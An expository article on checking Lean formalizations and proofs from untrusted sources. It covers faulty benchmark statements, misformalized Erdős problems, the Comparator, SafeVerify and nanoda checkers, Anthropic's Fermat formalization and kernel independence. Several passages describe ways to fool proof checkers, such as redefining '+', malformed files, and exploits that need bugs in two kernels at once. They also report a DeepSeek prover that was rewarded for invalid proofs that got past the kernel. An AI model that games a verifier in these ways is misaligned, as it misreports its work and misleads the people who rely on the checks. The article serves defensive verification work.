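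Comparator can check that the filled-in definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms. The Riemann answer passes these checks even though it only restates the question, because Lean's types don't distinguish a restatement from an informative answer. A solver could likewise define a numerical answer as "the smallest n with this property". Lean therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every solution with a definition hole.

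The alternative is to leave no answer for the solver to fill in. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) do this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, by asking the solver to prove a fixed statement or its negation. One of the original problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. This only works when there are few possible answers.

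### How often benchmark statements are wrong

Estimates of the share of faulty formal statements differ widely, even for the same benchmark. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, audited miniF2F by hand and found errors in about 40% of its formal statements. They also judged that most of the problems had been simplified below their intended difficulty.

Yang and colleagues, whose ProofGate audit found almost nothing wrong with the released proofs, classified 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems as misaligned. They compared each informal problem with its Lean statement using SBERT rather than human readers. SBERT is a language model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A pair counts as misaligned if its two lists are too far apart.

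This is a weak measure because the errors that matter are often tiny. Marking 1/4 as a real number repairs `mathd_algebra_275` but hardly changes the text. In an example from *FormalRx* (2026), a Lean statement that wrongly replaced the product of two functions with their sum scored higher than a correct statement of another problem. That example used BLEU, an older score based on shared words. SBERT is more sophisticated, but it also scores overall resemblance, so it is poorly suited to finding one wrong symbol. It can also give a correct statement a lower score for using unfamiliar notation.

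Yang and colleagues note that their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found for *ReForm* (2025), which would put the experts' figure between 14.0% and 16.4%. This agreement is not very reassuring, because two methods can flag the same number of problems without flagging the same ones, and moving the similarity threshold changes the total. The gap between the experts' rate and the 40% from Ospanov and colleagues probably reflects different standards for what counts as an error, and perhaps different versions of miniF2F, which has several.

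Experts make mistakes too. ReForm used six annotators, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. *Fyan* (2026) compares two automatic judges on 300 of the resulting labels. Exactly one judge was right on 67 pairs. By the original labels, Fyan's own judge was right on 22 of these and the simpler judge on 45. After the labels were rechecked, Fyan's judge was right on 43 and the simpler judge on 24. At least 21 labels must have changed, or 7% of the sample. The corrections favoured the paper's own judge, so they need an independent check.

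Careful review reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. DeepMind's collection requires a human to review every contribution, but an audit of 100 of its statements still found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had small changes of meaning that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a prover undeserved credit.

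Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing 10,318 statements. The checkers search for risky patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and then try to prove that each case is harmless. They raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that something was wrong. Half of those 398 concerned axioms in ProverBench. These counts don't give an error rate, because many statements appear in several versions and a warning may be a false alarm.

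Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. But on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, scores fell when the researchers used a corrected version, because some of the original statements had been too easy.

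### Erdős problems solved in the wrong version

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, which have become a popular target for AI provers. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether this was a big deal, and Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right.

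Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in this form. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in the original paper, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to apply to it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

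Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, which is a little unfair to whoever wrote the Lean statement. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The weakness that mattered was in Erdős's own wording, and comparing the Lean code with the website would not have revealed it. Problem 480 has a clearer translation error, since its Lean version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

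A count of solved problems can hide such differences. In 2026, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of the 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that it attempted. *Formal Conjectures* reports this as nine Erdős problems, which overstates the result even if all the proofs are valid. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to only seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. For problem 741, the result depends on what Erdős meant by "density": the system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

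### What can be done about it

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that a human check the question while the verifier checks the answer. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, shows why the human is needed. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI agent working on them. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and tried increasingly drastic rewrites until people constructed counterexamples. The project now recommends that a person review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that the statement be reviewed again if a `sorry` persists.

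Human review is slow, however. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts spent about eight person-months marking where the informal and formal texts agreed. Language models are cheaper but raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for errors in a set of known difficult cases, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

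Definitions are easier to test, because an author can prove small facts that should follow from them. *Formal Conjectures* reports that more than a third of the collection consists of such supporting statements. In the made-up example above, trying to prove that 6 is perfect would have exposed the mistake, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12. But errors tend to be in cases that nobody thought to test, such as 0 and 1.

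Another remedy is to try to prove a statement's negation. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the collection, trying to both prove and disprove each statement, and most of the results turn out to come from misformalizations. If the prover refutes a statement that mathematicians know to be true, the Lean version must be wrong. For an open problem, the refutation might be a real discovery, so a person has to check it.

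Trying to prove a statement's negation does not catch contradictory hypotheses. To refute "if H, then C", a prover needs a case in which H holds and C fails, and no such case exists if H is contradictory. This fault can be checked for by trying to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone. Rute was surprised to find such errors in ProverBench because DeepSeek's first prover paper had described tests for both false statements and contradictory hypotheses. Both tests would miss a true statement with consistent hypotheses that is too weak, like the easier version of problem 124.

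For famous problems, it helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that many people can inspect it and nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps, appeared in July 2026, and a formal proof confirmed it against a statement that was already in DeepMind's collection. Ordinary results don't get this attention. Timothy Chow argued in the discussion of standards that, even with a cooperative author, an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether a lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version.

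## Checking a proof from an untrusted source

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on who wrote it and why. The Lean 4.32 reference manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt can contain mistakes, and the tactics it uses can have bugs, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious attempt is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

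Lean's developers count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This strict classification is sensible, although "malicious" is an odd word for a model like DeepSeek's small prover, which had no evident intent to mislead. The model wasn't honest in the manual's sense either, because its training rewarded accepted proofs whether or not they were valid. Someone checking its proofs therefore faces much the same risk as with a hostile author who has searched for faults.

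Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, drew a similar lesson from the DeepSeek case, where everyday tactics were enough to get a theorem around the kernel. People had believed this was only possible if someone put suspicious metaprograms before the theorem. Rute worried that the next bug might involve a powerful tactic such as `grind` or `aesop`. Readers expect those tactics to do a lot in one line, so they would see nothing odd.

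Lean's manual is less consistent about when to use the strictest checks. It reserves them for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and "unaligned AI". An earlier edition listed only the first two. By the definition of "malicious", every AI proof that nobody has read needs the strictest checks, but a reader of the list might think a proof from an ordinary chatbot is exempt.

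### Six levels of checking

The table follows the manual's order and adds SafeVerify.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Unfinished proofs, failed tactics and `sorry` in the theorem itself | `sorry` in a lemma that the theorem uses; added axioms |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` anywhere in the proof; added axioms; native evaluation | Theorems that a metaprogram inserted without a kernel check |
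| lean4checker with `--fresh` | Inserted theorems; errors in how Lean handles its own records | Changed notation; a missing theorem; malformed `.olean` files |
| SafeVerify | A missing theorem; a changed statement; extra axioms | Faults in imported files; malformed `.olean` files; harmful code that runs during compilation |
| Comparator | Harmful code and malformed `.olean` files, as well as the faults above | A bug in Lean's kernel; an escape from the sandbox; a wrong statement in the trusted file |
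| Comparator with nanoda | A bug in only one of the two kernels | A bug that both kernels share; an escape from the sandbox; a wrong statement in the trusted file |

Lean's developers consider the check marks sufficient for everyday work by honest authors. They also recommend running lean4checker automatically in a project's routine tests, partly to deter simple attacks.

### What lean4checker and SafeVerify leave open

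Rute gave a two-line example of a file that passes lean4checker and still misleads its reader. The first line makes Lean interpret `+` between natural numbers as multiplication throughout the file. The second states and proves `1 + 0 = 0`, which is true for multiplication. `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious, and the command that displays the theorem prints `1 + 0 = 0`.

The kernel is working correctly here. The `+` sign has a hidden argument that specifies which addition to use, and the elaborator fills it in. In this file, the elaborator fills in the author's version of addition, but Lean still displays only `+`. To detect the change, a checker has to compare the complete terms with those in a copy of the statement from someone the user trusts.

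A checker must also be told which theorem to look for. In the same discussion, Carneiro agreed that checking an `.olean` file on its own is not enough, because the file could be empty, as in the DeepSeek case.

SafeVerify handles both problems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes two `.olean` files, a target and a submission, and replays both through the kernel. For every declaration in the target, the submission must contain one with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the target's version depends on a `sorry`.

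Rute asked whether Carneiro could break SafeVerify, and Carneiro noticed that it trusts the submission's imports. An author who can submit several files could put malformed declarations in one and import it into another. GasStationManager, SafeVerify's developer, replied that his website accepts only a single file, so the imports come from a fixed installation. Carneiro added that an imported file can contain code that runs as soon as Lean loads it, before any check starts.

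### How Comparator works

In that May 2025 discussion, Rute asked for an official tool whose failures Lean's developers would treat as seriously as kernel bugs. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO was building one by October, and he explained its design when Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked about it. Böving's starting point was that the user trusts one file, the challenge, and assumes that the other, the solution, may be "arbitrarily evil". According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, a check now goes as follows:

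1. The user writes the challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and lists the axioms that a proof may use. The solution file contains the same theorem with a proof. Because the user keeps the reference copy, a solver can't weaken the statement without Comparator noticing.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do. The sandbox program, landrun, lets the solution read any file but write only to device files and to `.lake`, the project's build directory. A metaprogram in the solution therefore can't edit the challenge file or replace the checking tool.
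3. A separate program called lean4export reads the compiled files and writes out their declarations and terms as text. It also runs in the sandbox. A malformed `.olean` file might take control of lean4export, but all it could do from there is send Comparator bad text.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem's statement is the same in both listings, and so is every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. This exposes Rute's trick, because the two statements refer to different additions. It also exposes a definition that keeps its name but has new contents.
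5. Comparator looks through the solution's proof for axioms that are not on the user's list. Since Comparator reads the listing directly, redefining `#print axioms` in the solution file has no effect.
6. Comparator sends the whole solution, including the library theorems it imports, through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user has enabled it. This catches any theorem that a metaprogram inserted without a check.

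Comparator exports the challenge before it builds the solution. The order matters because the solution can write to `.lake`, where Lean puts the compiled challenge.

The export format provides much of the protection. Each entry defines a name, a universe level, an expression or a declaration, and later entries refer back to earlier ones by number. The format has no tactics, notation or memory addresses, so a checker that reads it doesn't run the author's code or follow the author's pointers. Exporting turned Hanson's malformed number into an ordinary one. Böving also pointed out that once a proof has been exported, sending it to several kernels takes little extra effort.

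The code that checks the axioms and compares the statements was only 176 lines long in October 2025, according to Böving. When Joseph Myers asked about a solution that altered Lean's built-in library, Böving admitted that the early version of Comparator could miss a change to a part that the challenge didn't use. The current version always compares the built-in declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel.

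Comparator runs Lean's kernel inside its own process. According to its documentation, this is safe because the worst outcome is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, which could also happen in a separate process. This argument is weaker when nanoda is also in use, because a memory fault like the overflowing reference counter could, in principle, let a proof take over the process and report success even if nanoda would reject it.

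### What the user still has to trust

A successful check guarantees that the solution proves the statement in the challenge, using only the permitted axioms, under several assumptions:

- The challenge file states the intended theorem, and the files it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution on that machine outside the sandbox, because its code could have changed the challenge.
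- The sandbox works, along with the operating system and hardware beneath it, and the user isn't running Comparator from a privileged account. The recommended command adds a further restriction to guard against a vulnerability in landrun that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.
- Lean's logic is sound, and so is its kernel. With nanoda enabled, it is enough that no bug makes both kernels accept the same false proof.
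- Comparator's own code is correct.

The assumption about the kernel matters in practice, since one of the bugs of July 2026 got a false proof past Comparator. Users can avoid relying on landrun to contain the solution by building the project on another machine and copying over the finished `.lake` directory, so that Comparator doesn't need to run the solution's code. Niels Voss had suggested a similar division in Rute's earlier thread, running tactics on an untrusted machine and checking the result on a trusted one.

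The challenge file is harder to secure. Rute predicted that a large share of challenges would contain mistakes, and that many proofs would arrive without a challenge. He had hoped for a tool that extracts the challenge automatically from a finished proof, but Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness", because everything else depends on the challenge being right. Rute then suggested that the user restate the theorem independently and use the submitted proof to prove the new version. This should work well when the theorem is short and uses only standard definitions.

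Carneiro had proposed a simpler arrangement in May 2025. The user defines a proposition, such as the Riemann hypothesis, in a trusted file, and the kernel checks that the submitted proof has that type. He disliked using `sorry` in the statement because a solver might cite the unproved theorem, but Comparator's axiom check rejects such proofs. Rute replied that AI benchmarks don't usually state theorems in the form Carneiro wanted, and that this form becomes awkward when the solver must also supply a definition.

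### The cost during training

Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check an Erdős proof in October 2025, including a fresh kernel check of the parts of Mathlib that it exported. Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour, and he thought 20 seconds was acceptable for a one-time check. Böving guessed that AI training would need the check to finish within about a second.

Jannis Limperg said the delay matters in reinforcement learning because expensive graphics processors sit idle while Lean checks a batch of proofs. He wanted an option to trust a supplied copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded between checks. Böving described one way to do this, by treating the theorems in a trusted library as permitted axioms. Comparator would then skip their proofs but would still have to process the definitions.

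Böving nevertheless opposed a fast mode in the official tool. Most of the time goes into compiling, exporting and reading the files, the steps that provide the high assurance. He also wanted "checked by Comparator" to have a single meaning. Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so its failures would not damage trust in the full one. Limperg thought clear documentation could solve this problem, and that without an official fast mode people would write their own.

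Running many checks at once makes the delay more manageable. Each of DeepSeek's training rounds had 8,192 attempts. At 20 seconds per check, a round would take about 45 hours on one core but about three minutes on 1,000 cores, if they had enough memory. The actual time would be lower because only attempts that compile need the check. Still, leaving graphics processors idle for three minutes in every round would be expensive.

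Rute proposed using a fast check during training and a full one every night or week. If the full check rejects something that the fast one accepted, either Lean has a bug or the model has found an exploit. Fully checking a random sample would often be enough. If one accepted proof in 1,000 is false, a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one false proof.

Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could serve everyone, since AI developers differ in how they train their models and what they will pay for. He also questioned how much the DeepSeek exploit had harmed the model. GasStationManager answered that correct feedback could have taught the model to write real proofs instead. Vamshi and Yang's later audit suggests the harm was considerable.

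### False rejections and who needs Comparator

At the end of 2025, few people seemed to be using Comparator. When Rute (2025) asked several AI developers and mathematicians about it in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Boris Alexeev answered that he checked his AI-written Erdős proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". Comparator's rule against compiling the solution beforehand deterred him, because he often works on a solution for a long time and compiles it along the way.

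Chris Henson replied that a fresh copy of the project would satisfy the rule. Rute thought Alexeev could run Comparator even without one, because the rule guards against an attack that Rute considered beyond current AI systems and almost all Lean users. Böving confirmed that the rule was about solution code modifying the challenge file, but he could think of more sophisticated attacks. Making a fresh copy takes so little effort that there is no good reason to skip it, as long as the challenge comes from a trusted source.

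Comparator was also hard to install. Landrun requires Linux and the Go programming language, which nothing else in Lean's ecosystem needs. Hanson spent most of a day getting Comparator to run, and it worked only after he went back to an older version of Lean. Kim Morrison then published matching releases of Comparator and lean4export, and arranged for future Lean versions to get them automatically.

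Thomas Zhu reported that ByteDance's Seed-Prover team used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. The team's basic test rejected any proof with errors, `sorry` warnings or axioms beyond the standard three. For final submissions, the team also checked that the proved statement was definitionally equal to the original. This check occasionally rejected a legitimate proof. For example, adding `open Classical` above a theorem can change which decision procedure Lean inserts into the statement, and the kernel may be unable to show that the two versions are equal. The team inspected these cases by hand and found no cheating.

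Comparator could reject such proofs more often, because it requires the two statements to be identical as terms. Myers pointed out that even a different set of imports can make Lean fill in a hidden argument differently. An exact comparison is useful, though, when a problem requires an answer in a particular form, such as a numeral. Solvers can avoid most false rejections by copying the challenge's imports and opening lines. Rute was willing to accept a few false rejections as long as the tool never approved a wrong proof, which is the right priority for a final judge.

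The Lean FRO developed Comparator with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions, which test AI systems on mathematics and need a way to check untrusted Lean proofs. Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems uses Comparator to decide automatically which solutions count.

### How Anthropic checked Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much larger test of these methods. Claude agents wrote it in eleven days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean written by humans was the one-line statement of the goal. The version Anthropic checked has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines. Nobody can review that much code by hand, so the manual's rule for unreviewed AI proofs applies.

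The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which splits a large proof into "cards", each with one theorem. The platform compiles each card's proof separately and assumes the theorems it depends on. This makes parallel work easier, but a "Proved" mark on every card doesn't establish the final theorem. For instance, two cards could cite each other and both would still compile. About 25 minutes after the last card closed, Claude told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

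Anthropic's team first recompiled all the cards from source outside the platform. According to Claude's message, the planned test would check that each proof matched its card, that it used only the standard axioms and its declared dependencies, and that no dependencies were circular. The next day, the team built everything as a single Lean project whose build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms.

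The company then ran Comparator with a reference file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator confirmed the statement and the axioms and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Anthropic's public announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reports that the statement matches Mathlib's version. The fuller account explains that the project derives Mathlib's version from the one the agents proved, so an unusual definition somewhere in the 13 million lines can't have weakened the result.

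Finally, nanoda accepted every declaration. Anthropic counts Comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers, which is a little generous. Comparator's replay uses Lean's official kernel, so only nanoda checks the proof terms independently of that kernel. Anthropic had also added small patches to nanoda for speed, which it published and says leave the typing rules unchanged. These patches deserve a careful reading, because a cache that Lean's developers had added to the official kernel for speed led to one of the soundness bugs fixed in August.

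Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, repeated part of this work. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reported that he had compiled the code and run Comparator, and that "it checks out". If he compiled the files outside the sandbox first, he broke one of Comparator's conditions, but this would matter only if the files contained code designed to interfere with the check. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with about 500 GB of memory. He does not mention running nanoda.

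Anthropic has published the code, so others can repeat the checks, but they need a very large computer. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory, according to an assessment that Claude wrote for the company. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair, so rebuilding the proof whenever a new version of Lean fixes a kernel bug takes a lot of work. An exported listing should avoid most of that work, because a repaired kernel can check the old terms as long as it can still read the format.

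Comparator compared only the statement of the final theorem. According to Claude's assessment, the theorems labelled "Ribet", "Wiles" and "Mazur" are restricted versions, and the project's documentation includes a warning against citing them as formal proofs of the general results. The restrictions don't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, but anyone reusing an intermediate theorem has to check its statement and definitions separately.

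Buzzard had been 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right, and he thinks the formalization tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, so a mistake in the checking would have done little damage to mathematics. A mistake matters more for new results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked days later that people can now have AI generate their Lean code, and mentioned Lean's role in new papers on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. When a theorem has no earlier proof that mathematicians trust, outsiders need the trusted statement, the full source and the exact versions of the checking tools to repeat the check.

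## Independent kernels such as nanoda

The main independent kernel for Lean 4 is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It has fewer than 5,000 lines by de Moura's count. Comparator can run it after the official kernel, and the value of this second check depends on how likely both kernels are to be wrong about the same proof.

### What nanoda reads and what it recomputes

Bailey started nanoda when Lean 3 was current. He announced it in *Another Lean type checker* (Chris B, 2019), saying he was trying to learn more about Lean's internals. *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (Bailey, 2024) presented a version for Lean 4, written with support from the Lean FRO, and the book *Type Checking in Lean 4*. By June 2025 he had also set nanoda up to run automatically on every new tagged version of Mathlib.

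Nanoda reads the text that lean4export writes, not Lean source files or `.olean` files. Every node of every expression has its own entry in this text, so the files are long. The theorem n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 has a one-word proof in Lean, but in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion that Breitner (2026) opened about a new test site for kernels, James Hanson reported that exporting the theorem with the definitions it needs takes 572 lines.

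Nanoda repeats the whole type check from these entries, using its own test for definitional equality. It also derives each inductive type's recursor from the constructors and checks that it matches the one in the file. The export format has no field for the hash codes that Böving thought somebody could forge, so nanoda calculates its own.

Nanoda also enforces a list of permitted axioms. Exports that include Lean's core library contain `sorryAx` even when no proof uses it, so a checker can't reject every file that contains it. In the sample configuration that Bailey posted, nanoda leaves out any axiom that isn't on the list. A theorem that depends on `sorryAx` then refers to a missing axiom, and the check fails.

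The official kernel is part of a larger system, whereas nanoda only has to check finished files. When Hanson asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast on Mathlib, Bailey answered that this narrower task allows "more spartan data structures" and simpler memory management. He also suspected that his way of numbering variables, by how deeply they are nested, helps nanoda reuse earlier results. Users who distrust nanoda's built-in arithmetic can switch it off and rely on the definitions, but checking is then much slower.

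A kernel's programming language also affects how safely it fails. The official kernel once had a function that assumed it could always unfold a definition. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, unfolding failed if a term gave a constant the wrong number of universe levels, and the kernel then corrupted its own memory. Ordinary Rust code would normally stop with an error instead, which is much safer.

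### The overlap argument

If a user requires both the official kernel and nanoda to accept a proof, a false proof can get through only if both kernels accept it. Adding a kernel therefore can't let in more false proofs, as long as a proof can't take over the program that runs the check. But it can make the user lose more valid proofs, since a rejection by either kernel is enough to rule a proof out.

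How much smaller the overlap is depends on a conditional probability:

*P(both accept) = P(A) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)*

If the kernels fail independently, the second factor is just P(B). Suppose each kernel accepts one in 1,000 of the broken proofs produced by a faulty tactic. Both would then accept one in a million. Multiplying is reasonable here if the two kernels' faults are unrelated, because the tactic's author wasn't trying to exploit either of them.

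It is not reasonable for someone who is looking for a member of A ∩ B. An attacker doesn't draw proofs at random and needs only one member, so the risk depends on whether the overlap is empty and, if it isn't, how hard a member is to find, rather than on how rare members are. The source code of both kernels is public, so an attacker can compare the two programs and look for inputs that both handle badly.

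AI training falls somewhere between accident and attack. In the earlier hypothetical, a model makes 640,000 attempts at theorems it can't prove, and one in 1,000 fools the checker. Adding a second kernel that fails independently at the same rate would cut the expected number of false rewards from 640 to 0.64, but it would still leave a 47% chance of at least one. Training would then strongly reinforce that false proof, and later attempts would no longer be independent draws. When the reward requires both kernels to accept a proof, every false proof that training reinforces is one that fools both.

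The overlap can have members even if the kernels have no bug in common. Suppose that the expressions s and t both have the correct value 1. The official kernel wrongly computes t as 0, nanoda wrongly computes s as 0, and each gets the other expression right. Define h(x, y) to be the proposition `False` if x and y are both 1, and `True` otherwise. Then:

1. The official kernel computes h(t, s) as h(0, 1), which is `True`, so it accepts the trivial proof of h(t, s).
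2. Nanoda computes h(t, s) as h(1, 0), which is also `True`, so it accepts the same proof.
3. Ordinary theorems show that t = 1 and s = 1. Substituting these into h(t, s) gives h(1, 1), which is `False`.

The expressions are made up, but the remainder bug of January 2021 gave Lean's kernel such a t, 1 mod 0. The trick needs bugs that change the result of a computation, and other kinds of bug may not combine this way. Still, showing that nanoda rejects the known exploit for a bug in the official kernel is not enough, because an attacker who also knows of a bug in nanoda may be able to build one proof that uses both. We can be sure that no false proof passes both kernels only if at least one of them accepts no false proofs.

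### Ported code and a missing specification

Kernels are likely to share bugs if their authors copied from each other. Carneiro's lean4lean follows the C++ code closely, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the official kernel and isn't really independent. Lean4lean is still useful for catching mistakes that come from C++ itself, such as the memory corruption above, but much less useful for catching errors in the logic.

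Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork, or modified copy, of nanoda that handles variables differently. Sonanoda, another fork, saves time by skipping a type comparison that its author considers unnecessary when the surrounding terms are well typed. Someone who runs nanoda together with one of its forks is mostly running the same code twice.

Bailey didn't port the official kernel, but there is no complete specification of what a Lean kernel should accept. In January 2026, Hanson noticed that nanoda accepted a declaration marked as a theorem whose statement was not a proposition. The official kernel rejects such declarations. Hanson doubted that the difference mattered, and Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove `False`. But Breitner had little besides the official kernel to use as a specification, so he preferred that checkers agree even on cosmetic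 points. Bailey replied half an hour after Hanson's question, having already added the missing check.

That change was harmless and probably good, but it shows how independent kernels come to resemble the official one. If the official kernel handles some rare kind of term incorrectly, a programmer who treats its behaviour as correct will reproduce the mistake without copying any code. Breitner raised the general problem in February, when he asked whether the specification was simply the official kernel, "including all possible incompletenesses".

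### nat-rec-rules and the fields of the export file

The kernels also read the same file. An exported inductive type comes with its recursor, the recursor's computation rules, and a few facts about them. A checker could save work by using these without checking them, but whoever wrote the file would then determine part of the logic.

Nanoda once did this by accident. A correct checker works out the rules from the constructors and compares them with the rules in the file. Nanoda instead compared the rules in the file with themselves, so the comparison always succeeded. The nat-rec-rules test exploits this bug in 128 lines.

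In the file's recursor for natural numbers, the rule for m + 1 ignores the value at m and always returns the value at zero. Addition shows what goes wrong. Lean defines n + m by recursion on m, starting from n and taking the successor m times. With the false rule, a contradiction follows like this:

1. For a variable m, nanoda has to use the recursor. The false rule turns 1 + (m + 1) into the value at zero, which is 1. Nanoda therefore accepts the theorem that 1 + (m + 1) = 1 for every m.
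2. For m = 0 this theorem says that 1 + 1 = 1.
3. For actual numerals, nanoda uses its built-in arithmetic instead of the recursor and finds that 1 + 1 = 2.
4. So 1 = 2. The built-in test for equality still finds that 1 and 2 are different, and the two results together prove `False`.

The rules in a file from lean4export are correct, so comparing them with themselves gives the same answer as comparing them with the right ones. Nanoda could therefore have checked all of Mathlib without giving a wrong verdict. The mistake showed only when somebody wrote a file with false rules.

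Other fields need the same care. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel designed to derive both the computation rules and a property called K instead of reading them from the file. K lets a recursor compute before the kernel has determined which constructor built its argument, which is correct only for certain propositions, such as equality. Nanoda now rejects the test files that give false values for K.

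Nanoda had another soundness bug that did not depend on these fields. It concerned imax(u, v), an operation on universe levels that gives 0 if v is 0 and the larger of u and v otherwise. When nanoda compared imax(u, v) + 1 with imax(u, v), it dropped the "+ 1" and treated the first as no larger than the second. An author could use this to move a type into a universe below its own, and so pass off a type with two different elements as a proposition. Proof irrelevance then makes the two elements equal, which leads quickly to `False`. Bailey fixed this bug as well.

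The official kernel rejects both of these files, so a user who ran it together with nanoda would have been safe from either one.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Long before Lean existed, engineers had tested the assumption that teams working separately on the same program would make unrelated mistakes. Some designers of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, relied on this assumption when they proposed having several teams each write the program and choosing the output by vote.

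John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested more thoroughly.

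Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about a tenth as many joint failures, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes, apparently because parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

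In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but still much less often than a single version failed, so a second program is useful. The result is, if anything, optimistic for Lean, because the inputs were random and nobody was searching for ones that would defeat several programs at once. The students who wrote the programs also had a written specification, whereas developers of Lean kernels often have to look at the official kernel to see what it does.

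### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. The site runs each kernel on a set of exported files, which include valid proofs that the kernel must accept, from small examples to all of Mathlib, and invalid proofs that it must reject. Many of the invalid files would be accepted as proofs of `False` by a kernel that makes a particular mistake. Breitner also wrote a series of small tests that introduce developers of new kernels to Lean's type system one feature at a time. By late February, writing these tests had exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean.

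Lean Kernel Arena had 5 kernels in February and 7 in March, when there were 133 tests. By late November, it listed 36 entries and 277 tests, of which 150 are must-accept and 97 are must-reject. The other 30 are corner cases with no expected answer. Because there is no specification to settle them, the arena records what each kernel does without marking it right or wrong.

The 36 entries include fewer than 36 independent kernels, because two are versions of the official kernel and several others are variants of one program, such as kefir and the same code compiled for web browsers. The entries are still varied, with some written in Haskell, C#, Java, Python, Fortran, COBOL and x86-64 assembly. One uses TeX, a typesetting language, but it runs out of time on most of the larger files.

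Nine entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same invalid file, which, judging by its name, tests computation rules for nested inductive types. Four of these six are written in different languages and accept few of the 97 invalid files: nanoclo (Rust) accepts two, vow-lean-kernel (Vow) two, lazylean (C++) three and metalean-slow (Lean) four. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all four would accept the same file would be about one in 19,000.

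This calculation is rough, because the four were chosen after the results were known and their developers may have borrowed from each other. The explanation that Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests is also plausible, since nested types are a hard part of the kernel and Lean's developers got them wrong too.

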